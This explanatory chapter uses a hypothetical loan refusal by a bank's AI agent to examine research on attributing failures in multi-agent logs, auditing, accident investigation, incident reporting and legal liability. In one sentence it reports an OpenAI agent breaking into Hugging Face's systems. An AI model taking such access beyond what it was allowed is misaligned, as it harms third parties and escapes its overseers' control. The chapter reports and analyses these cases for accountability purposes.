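Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several of them on logs from the benchmark, run in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the right step in 52% of short runs, which average 9 steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of long runs, which average 29. The test sets were small. The percentages are consistent with 33 correct answers out of 63 and 11 out of 28, so the true rate for long runs could be anywhere from about 21% to 57%. At the reported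 rates, an investigator who relied on a model's answer would identify the wrong step about half the time or more, though stronger models have since appeared and may do better.

Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether small models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. They trained a simple classifier to find the decisive step from a model's internal activity. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the classifier was right in 48% of short runs, compared with 14% for the best way of prompting the model. The comparison is not quite even, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and may have picked up the labellers' habits as well as information about errors.

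A better procedure can also make up for an older model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that let GPT-4o find the right step in 50% of the 126 short runs and 33% of the 58 long ones. The method works backwards from the wrong answer, looks for places where agents repeat themselves without making progress, and selects up to four candidate steps. The model then judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

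However, it only imagines the correction, and the experts who labelled the benchmark did not rerun the systems either. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues for real reruns in its title. The evidence so far suggests that better logs help more than reruns. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. They estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures from such logs. On their own set of 220 failures, adding the missing inputs and details of each system's design raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step from 17% to 30%. Also letting the investigating software rerun the system raised it only to 33%.

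### Checking what each step did with its information

Several steps in Moss's log look wrong because the scoring tool and the letter both used the other man's defaults, but only one step introduced the error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) presents a method for finding that step by checking handoffs, the points where one step uses information from another. In one of its examples, a program correctly worked out that Braintree and Honolulu were the two US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. Tracing the answer back to the program would have cast suspicion on a correct step.

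BLADE relies on Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. It works in four stages:

1. For each step, Jev estimates which earlier step it depends on, and which it repeats, contradicts or repairs.
2. BLADE selects at most two likely sources for each step. It does not check every possible handoff.
3. Jev judges how the receiving step used each source. It may have used the information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it.
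4. Jev reads the whole run again together with these findings and selects the decisive step. It can select any step, including one that the earlier checks did not flag.

On Moss's run, the method should ideally find the following.

| Handoff | What the receiving step did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Search result to choice of file | Accepted the file without comparing dates of birth | New error |
| Choice of file to scoring request | Sent the chosen file to the scoring tool | Error passed on |
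| Score to refusal letter | Gave a reason that fitted the file | Error passed on |

Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs in five groups. In every group, BLADE found the decisive step more often than Jev did by reading the whole log, with a margin of 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points. The improvement seems to come from the handoff checks. In the four groups where the researchers tested this, knowing which steps depended on which gave mixed results, while adding the checks raised accuracy by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points. The whole exercise cost about $1.90, so a bank could easily afford to run it on every complaint.

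The overall figures overstate accuracy on natural failures, because researchers deliberately inserted the errors in all but 184 of the runs. BLADE found the right step 81% of the time in the largest group of runs with inserted errors, but 31% of the time in the long runs from Who&When, where the failures were natural. It got four more of those 58 runs right than reading the whole log did, and a simpler method that repeatedly halves the log did equally well.

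A flagged handoff is also weak evidence by itself. In the runs with natural failures, 12% of the steps that BLADE flagged for a new error were decisive, compared with 5% of the steps it did not flag. An auditor could use such flags to decide what to read first, but should not report them as findings.

### When experts name different steps

All these scores assume that each failure has one right answer. Kim and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked three experts to read 289 failed runs independently and mark every step that had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% were marked by just one.

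Many of these disagreements are reasonable, according to In and colleagues, because people have different ideas of how the agents should have done the task. If one expert expects an agent to search the web first and another is happy for it to start by writing code, they will disagree about where it went wrong. Similarly, in Moss's case, an engineer might blame the search, a data specialist might blame the acceptance of a file with the wrong date of birth, and a compliance officer might blame the sending of the letter without approval.

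Researchers concluded that earlier benchmarks understated models' ability to find the step that caused an outcome by marking defensible answers wrong. They ran each model three times, ranked the steps by how often the model named them as the cause, and compared this ranking with one from experts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. These scores support part of the researchers' conclusion, but the score for long runs leaves a lot of room for improvement.

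When the experts disagreed, some of them may have been wrong. The long logs averaged 33 steps, and an expert who marked a step alone may have noticed something that the other two missed. A clearer rule might also reduce the disagreement. Chen and colleagues defined the decisive step more specifically for their labellers, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Agreement between the labellers' first, independent answers was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The comparison is only suggestive, because different people were reading different logs.

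A clearer rule still involves a choice about responsibility. According to Chen and colleagues, if an agent makes a mistake that a later checker should have caught, the decisive step is the checker's failure to catch it, because until then the system could have recovered. Who&When would choose the original mistake. Suppose Ostrand had added a component to compare dates of birth, and it had failed. The decisive step would be the search under Who&When, but the new component's failure under Chen and colleagues' rule. If Larkfield applied that rule with Pryce as the checker, the decisive step would be her failure to catch the mistake, even though she had been told that the agent compared the dates itself. An inquiry should therefore choose its rule before it looks for the step, and report the other serious candidates along with its choice.

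### A faulty component and a blameworthy person

The papers on Who&When call the agent that made the decisive error the "failure-responsible agent". The term means only that developers should look there for the fault. If the search function caused Moss's refusal, Ostrand can repair the function, but blaming it would be pointless. Whoever wrote or supervised the function is not automatically to blame either.

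Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across all the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

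The same calculation applies to the Larkfield manager who launched the harder version of the agent without a second check. A manager who knew the test results would have put the chance of at least one wrong file in 40,000 applications at about 86%. A second check would have prevented any such error, so the manager's degree of responsibility would be 1 whenever one occurred. If the manager did know the results, their degree of blame is therefore about 0.86 for giving some applicant the wrong file, but only 1 in 20,000 for giving Moss the wrong file. The answer again depends on how specifically the inquiry describes the error.

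If the manager never read the test report and believed that the agent always compared dates, the degree of blame is 0. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. A lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger, which was well documented, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The calculation then uses what the doctor ought to have believed, and the degree of blame is high. The same argument works against a manager who ignored a test report, but it is much weaker against Pryce, who had been taught in training that the dates were checked.

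The definition leaves out a person's intentions and the alternatives open to them, and Chockler and Halpern accept that moral judgement requires both. A manager who launched the agent to save money and one who launched it because the old process made more mistakes could have the same degree of blame. An inquiry would need the minutes of the meeting where Larkfield approved the launch to tell them apart, because rerunning the agent can't show why it was launched.

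## Audits and accident investigations

The log, the test reports and the minutes of the launch meeting could together explain most of Moss's refusal, but only if somebody competent obtains and reads them. That person might be an internal auditor, who works for the company that built or uses the system, or an outside auditor, whom the company usually chooses and pays. After a serious accident, it might be a public investigator, who works for the state.

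| | Internal auditor | Outside auditor | Public accident investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, training data, drafts and colleagues | What the company hands over, or only the system's outputs | Whatever the law lets the investigator demand |
| Independence | Employee of the company | No stake in the result, but often a fee from the company | Separate from the industry and its regulator |
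| Timing | Before release as well as after | Usually after release | After an accident |
| Power | Can advise managers not to release | Can give or refuse a good opinion | Can publish findings and recommend changes, but not punish |

Ostrand therefore employs the person who can most easily access its code, and the person with the strongest legal powers gets involved only after someone has been hurt.

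### An audit from the inside

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure for internal audits. They argue that outside auditors tend to arrive after a system has already affected people, and that trade secrecy keeps training data and unfinished models from them. An employee can see both, and can object before the release. If Ostrand's auditors had applied the procedure to the lending agent, its five stages might have gone like this:

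1. Scoping. The auditors ask what the agent is for and whom it could hurt. They write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which might mention that a refused applicant could lose a livelihood.
2. Mapping. They find out who built which part and interview those people, which produces a stakeholder map and a field study. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineer's list of the ways a design could fail and what would follow. "Agent retrieves a namesake's file" belongs on it.
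3. Artifact collection. They use a design checklist to see whether the product team has written the documents it should have, including datasheets and model cards.
4. Testing. They try to make the agent fail, starting with the most serious risks, for example by giving it pairs of applicants who share a name. This stage produces test results and a chart that ranks each risk by likelihood and severity.
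5. Reflection. They compare the results with the company's stated principles and agree on a plan for repairs with the engineers. All the documents go into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and the auditors write a summary report.

If a document is missing at the third stage, the auditors may either require the team to write it or write it themselves. A document written this late should carry the date it was actually written.

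Raji and colleagues try their audit procedure on two hypothetical products. For a photo booth that detects smiles, the auditors notice that most people in the training data are under 46, and the company might add more varied faces before release. For a tool that screens families for child abuse, the company might cancel the project. But the procedure does not require managers to follow the auditors' advice. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the people they audit, and that an audit can turn into reputation management.

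Doctors have since adapted the procedure for medicine in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, published by Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues in 2022. The same year, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported an audit of a model that finds hip fractures in X-rays. It did better than five radiologists overall, but the overall score didn't reflect two problems. The model made more errors on patients with abnormal bones, and its cut-off behaved quite differently on scans from elsewhere.

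Raji later put more weight on outsiders. In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji and three co-authors compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation and concluded that audits alone were unlikely to make anyone accountable for algorithms. Much depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor is allowed to see and what happens to the report.

### IEEE's certificate

IEEE offers companies a certificate through its CertifAIEd programme. The programme's specification for accountability, which is not an IEEE standard, lists five things that support accountability: good governance, clarity about how the system operates, human oversight, information and choices for users, and upkeep of the company's ethical policies. It also lists three things that undermine accountability: errors, rubber-stamping and missing records.

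Each item comes with requirements, the evidence that would satisfy them and the parties who must supply it. These can be the developer, the integrator who assembles the system, the operator, the maintainer or the regulator. An assessor scores the evidence from 1 to 5, and 3 is usually a pass. The assessor separately reports whether any mandatory requirement has critical problems, so a good overall score should not conceal a serious failure.

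A system must satisfy more requirements the higher its risk, and the highest of the three risk levels requires all of them. Larkfield's agent would presumably be at that level because a wrongful refusal can harm someone's welfare. IEEE also lists algorithmic banking among the uses that need human review throughout the system's life.

Larkfield could probably produce much of the evidence for human oversight, such as a chart of who is responsible for what, a protocol for intervening and a manager's signature, even if Pryce had only 30 seconds for each file. The specification elsewhere lists interviews with employees as evidence, and an assessor would learn more from asking Pryce how she spends her day than from reading the protocol. IEEE warns that a certificate becomes less reliable as technology, law and practice change.

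### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best test so far of compulsory outside audits. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group the tool selects most often. In an example from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is

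$$\frac{40/100}{50/100}=0.8.$$

US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though only as a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

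For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. The students searched as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then verified the results and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed. They found that 18 employers (5%) had published an audit report and 13 (3%) had published a notice to candidates. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

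These numbers do not show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover theirs. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation.

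The published results may also be unusually favourable. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools fell below that mark, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. An employer might reasonably fear that a low ratio would help someone sue, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

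Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits from 44 reports and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because an audit can contain many ratios. Wright and colleagues found about 30 per report. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, the share of such reports with at least one low ratio would be

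$$1-\left(1-\frac{9}{386}\right)^{30}\approx 51\%.$$

The city did little to enforce the law at first. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software ranked them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department accepted most of the recommendations, including better routing of complaints.

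Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) also describes a city strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff will help with bad audits and lost complaints, but unless the city changes the rule or challenges employers' decisions, employers will still decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit every audit to a public repository, which would at least stop them from quietly replacing an old audit.

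### What a bias audit cannot tell one applicant

Suppose one of the 60 women the tool rejected in the example above was well qualified, but the tool had read another woman's CV by mistake. If it had read the right one, 41 women would have advanced and the ratio would have been 0.82, so the audit would have looked almost the same. If a second mistake had advanced a woman who should have been rejected, the two errors would have cancelled out and the ratio would not have changed.

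A bad ratio doesn't settle an individual case either. If the tool had advanced only 25 women, the ratio would be 0.5. Suppose a fair tool would have advanced the same 25 women and 25 more. Then 25 of the 75 rejected women lost their chance unfairly, but the ratio does not identify them. A rejected woman would have good reason to ask for her file, and only the file could show whether she was one of the 25.

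An audit under Local Law 144 may not reflect how the employer that published it uses the tool. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and each employer may set its own cut-off. Some audits used test data instead, and Gerchick and colleagues found cases where a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

Missing information adds to the uncertainty. If 25 more people applied in the example but did not give their sex, and all were women, the selection rate for women would be somewhere between

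$$\frac{40}{100+25}=0.32\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{40+25}{100+25}=0.52.$$

Dividing that by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio from 0.64 to 1.04. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for audits that disclosed how many applicants' details were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. That case is unlikely because it assigns everyone with missing details to a single group. But the figure was still 28% when the researchers assumed those applicants resembled the rest.

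An audit of Larkfield's refusals would have the same limits, but it could show whether mistaken identity is more common in some ethnic groups. Moss's file cannot show this, because it takes figures for many applicants. The US consumer bureau's withdrawn opinion on name matching warned that such errors were likely to be more common among Hispanic, Asian and Black people, because fewer surnames are in use in those groups.

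### How aviation investigates

Air accident investigators examine one event in depth, under rules that keep the inquiry separate from punishment. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, makes preventing accidents, not apportioning blame or liability, the only purpose of an investigation.

In 1975, for example, Congress made the US National Transportation Safety Board fully independent, partly so that it could criticise the government's own aviation regulator. The board can demand records and testimony, but it cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. It invites manufacturers and airlines to contribute technical knowledge, at some risk to its independence, but excludes lawyers and insurers from that role.

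Annex 13 also restricts the use of witness statements and cockpit voice recordings for purposes other than accident investigation, unless a competent authority decides that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to future investigations. In the United States, nobody may use the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. But its investigators' factual reports are admissible, so a court can learn what happened and reach its own conclusion about fault.

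The separation is less complete in public, because the board states a "probable cause" that readers easily take as a verdict. Its finding about the operator in the Tempe crash is an example.

### Investigators for robots and AI

In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), by Alan Winfield and colleagues, drafts a procedure for investigating robot accidents and builds on an earlier proposal for a robot flight recorder. In its example, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. The recorder could show whether the robot detected the fall, but investigators would also have to interview the neighbour and the people who designed the alarm.

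AI agents would be harder to investigate because the evidence is often spread across companies, as it was when an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. An investigator with the right to see both companies' logs might have found the source of the break-in sooner.

The United States has tried a similar board for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to investigate major intrusions. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its customers' email, and criticised the company's security culture. However, the board was created by executive order and could not compel anyone to give evidence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating intrusions into American telephone companies. A board for AI would need a statute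 to establish its independence and powers.

A board would also have to choose its cases. According to Raji and colleagues, airlines have about one accident for every two million flights. The harder version of the lending agent uses the wrong file once in 20,000 applications, so a board could never investigate every such error. It could instead investigate name matching across many lenders, with Moss's refusal as one example.

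### Duties to report

Investigators can choose cases well only if they hear about incidents. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the authority that supervises the market. Serious incidents are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer normally has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only 10 days for a death and two for the most disruptive cases. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must inform the developer and the authority.

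Article 73 also protects evidence. The developer has to investigate, but it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. For example, Ostrand could not replace the search function first and then report that the agent worked properly.

It is less clear whether Ostrand would have to report the refusal of Moss's loan. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats misclassification as a possible malfunction, and using another man's file looks similar. For the refusal to be reportable, it would also have to breach a duty that protects fundamental rights. Moss would have an argument, because EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but a company could easily conclude that one refused loan was not serious enough.

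*Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, and the act's main rules for credit scoring begin in December 2027. Ostrand may therefore have nothing to report under Article 73 before then.

US road safety regulators have required reports of certain crashes involving automated cars since 2021. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

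### Truth first, blame later?

The European Commission wants Article 73 to detect risks early and to ensure accountability. In aviation, different bodies often do these two jobs, because people are less willing to report a mistake to someone who can punish them for it. When the US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, pilots did not trust it. NASA, which had no power to penalise them, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has since received more than two million.

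In 2001 Denmark began requiring air traffic controllers and other aviation staff to report incidents, but it kept the reports confidential and largely protected the people who made them from punishment. According to Peter Majgård Nørbjerg of Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to over 900 in the first year. Some of the increase must be due to the new obligation, and many of the reports probably concerned minor events. Even so, it is hard to believe that controllers would have been as frank if they could have lost their licences over any report.

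Protected testimony would be most useful for facts that nobody wrote down. The log can show that the agent left out the date of birth, but an engineer may be the only person who remembers that a colleague raised the problem and a manager dismissed it. That engineer has good reason to keep quiet if their testimony could be used in a lawsuit.

The main objection to accident investigations is that victims have to wait. The board took 20 months to report on the Tempe crash, and a company can use a long inquiry as an excuse not to answer questions until it ends. If courts cannot use what witnesses tell investigators, some people who behaved recklessly may never face consequences. Passengers' families are in a better position than Moss, because an airline must compensate them up to a fixed amount without proof of fault. Airlines also have a strong commercial reason to learn from crashes, whereas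 a bank may hardly notice that it has turned away a good customer.

These objections seem to rule out making everyone wait for a no-blame inquiry, but not the inquiry itself. Larkfield can correct the file and reconsider Moss's application on the day it discovers the mistake. A regulator can examine the logs and test reports while the investigators interview staff, as long as the law protects only what people tell the investigators, not records that already existed. The law can also deny protection for deliberate or reckless conduct.

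An inquiry can protect witnesses and also name individuals. Australian law generally prevents courts from using a witness's evidence to a royal commission against that witness, but the Robodebt commission could still compel officials to testify, publish what they had known and criticise them by name.

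## Whom the law holds answerable

An inquiry can find out why Larkfield refused Moss and still not get him any money. If he lost €4,000 of work because he had no van, he needs a legal rule that makes somebody liable for the loss, and each available rule requires different proof.

| Route | What the claimant has to prove | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | The act or statement was the company's own, and it broke some other rule | The deployer |
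| Data protection (EU) | A breach of the data rules, and damage from it | The company that decided how to use the data |
| Discrimination | Worse results for a protected group and, to reach a supplier, that the employer delegated the choice to it | The employer, and perhaps the supplier |
| Negligence | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and damage from it | Whichever company was careless |
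| Strict product liability | A defect, and damage of a listed kind from it | The manufacturer |

Pryce is unlikely to pay under any of these. An employer is normally liable for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, and it is also the one with money and insurance.

### The company's own words

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, but Air Canada then refused the refund.

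In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a small claim over a chatbot's statement as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed them a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

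Records helped Moffatt a good deal. They had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline relied on a contract that it did not produce, and gave no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped Air Canada, accepted Moffatt's figure and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (This seems to be C$10 too little. The two tickets cost C$1,640.36, but the decision gives the total as C$1,630.36.)

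Moss could just as easily show that the refusal was Larkfield's own act, since the letter carries the bank's name. But he would also have to show that the refusal broke a rule, because he did not rely on a false statement and a bank is generally free to turn people down.

A German case resembles his more closely. In January 2026, a Google search for the online shop Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview, the summary Google shows with its search results. The overview stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. The system had linked the shop to unconnected companies, including the similarly named Medienverlag24, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the shop or its publisher.

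On 28 May the regional court LG München I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. German courts had long treated search engines as go-betweens, which have to act only once somebody reports an obvious violation. The Munich judges held that the overview was Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, it contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, and only Google could change the algorithms behind it. They added that the publisher would otherwise have had nobody to sue over the claims that the linked sites had never made.

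The publisher did not have to prove that Google had been careless, because it was seeking an injunction rather than damages. It had to show that the overview had appeared and that the claims harmed its reputation. Google then had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the publisher lost on a statement that it worked with a debt collector. The judges did not think that statement was damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, so the publisher had to prove it false and did not.

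Both Air Canada and Google argued that users could have checked the information. In Air Canada's case, Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The Munich judges compared Google's users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, where a headline that makes sense by itself can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it.

Other German courts may not follow Munich. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling, issued four days later, in which the court declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial communication because users understand that they draw on other people's websites. The two rulings may be compatible, because the Berlin case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, and a statement can be Google's own without being commercial communication. *Who Speaks When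 the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) finds the German courts converging on liability but does not discuss the Berlin decision. The Federal Court of Justice will consider the question in an appeal from a court in Hamm, and Google is also set to appeal the Munich ruling (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues for a general rule that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, a company could replace its writers or lawyers with software, save their wages, and also escape liability for the software's mistakes. The rule seems right for statements and for decisions like Larkfield's, where the company deployed the system to speak or decide for it. It is harder to apply when an agent does something nobody wanted.

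### Whose act is the decision?

It is also harder to tell who is answerable when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The German credit bureau SCHUFA gave a lender a negative assessment of an applicant known in court papers as OQ, and the lender refused the loan. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

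In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the lender had made a decision, the applicant would have to question the lender, which did not know how the score was calculated, and the bureau that calculated it would not have to answer.

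If Larkfield had bought Moss's score of 412 from an outside bureau, and a score under 500 nearly always led to a refusal, the bureau would probably have made an automated decision about him. If the bank runs the scoring tool itself, the decision is the bank's. The ruling does not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as a decision, so companies can argue about that. Larkfield would struggle to argue that Pryce made the decision, because she never opened the file.

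The SCHUFA judgment determines who has to obey the rules on automated decisions, but it does not provide compensation. Moss could seek compensation under another article of the same regulation, which covers damage from a breach. He would have to prove the breach, the damage and the link between them. Larkfield would then have to prove that it was in no way responsible. Using another man's file arguably breaches the requirement that personal data be accurate. A claim under this article looks like his best route in Europe, since it covers financial loss and does not require him to explain how the agent's search works.

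### Reaching the supplier

American credit bureaus have had a legal duty of accuracy since the 1970s, and Sergio Ramirez sued TransUnion under it after the false terrorist alert. A jury awarded the group of 8,185 people over $60 million, or about $7,300 each. The Supreme Court later ruled that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to a business could claim damages, because the other alerts had stayed in the bureau's files. Moss's file reached a scoring tool and caused him to lose a loan, so he would meet that test if an outside bureau had supplied the file.

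Most suppliers of AI have no such duty, so claimants have to extend older laws to cover them. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination, alleging that he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through its software. Workday was not the prospective employer, but in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let the case continue on the theory that it was the employers' agent. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), employers had plausibly delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates.

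The case has survived several attempts to end or narrow it:

- In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claims to go ahead provisionally on behalf of a group that, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), may include millions of applicants. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can still argue, after the exchange of evidence, that their situations are too different.
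- In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over a practice that merely has worse effects on older people. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin rejected the argument, HR Dive reports.
- On 22 June 2026 she let claims under California's own law proceed while dismissing part of the case, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Miller (2026), in *Workday must face nationwide discrimination claims over AI tools*, quotes her reason, which was that Workday had allegedly taken part in the misconduct from its California headquarters.

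No court has yet found that the software discriminates. The plaintiffs still have to prove that it puts applicants over 40 at a disadvantage, but they don't have to prove that anyone intended this. The agency theory could help them prove the disadvantage as well as give them another defendant. If 1,000 employers each rejected a few older applicants, no single employer's figures would show much, but Workday's figures for all of them might.

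The theory would not help Moss much. A single refusal based on the wrong file is not evidence of discrimination, even if name-matching errors are more common in some ethnic groups. The theory also does not cover a company that rents Ostrand a language model, because such a company makes no lending decisions for anyone. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for agents, especially in the liability of model developers.

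Larkfield might pay Moss and then recover the money from Ostrand under their contract. This would shift the loss from Larkfield to Ostrand without affecting Moss's claim. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) summarises advice from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, which points out that contracts between businesses and their vendors do not bind consumers or regulators.

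### Negligence, and the risk that care leaves behind

A claimant can in principle sue any company in the chain for negligence. They must show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused damage. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no prior relationship with the company, which would be a problem for Moss if he sued Ostrand.

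To decide what counts as reasonable care, American courts sometimes use a formula from a 1947 judgment by Learned Hand. A precaution is required if

$$B < P\times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of taking it, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. The harder version of the lending agent should use the wrong file about twice in 40,000 applications. At €4,000 for each mistake, the expected loss is €8,000. If comparing the dates of birth would cost €1,000, it is negligent not to do it.

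With the comparison in place, the agent can confuse an applicant only with a defaulter who has the same name and the same date of birth. Suppose again that one applicant in 20 shares a name with someone who has defaulted, and that dates of birth are spread evenly over 50 years, or about 18,250 days. Such a double then exists for one applicant in 365,000. Even if the agent always picked the defaulter, the expected loss over 40,000 applications would be

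$$\frac{40{,}000}{365{,}000}\times €4{,}000\approx €438.$$

Calling every applicant might prevent this, but at €5 a call it would cost €200,000. Under Hand's formula, the bank can reasonably skip the calls. If the mix-up happens anyway, the applicant loses as much as Moss did, but nobody pays for the loss because nobody was careless.

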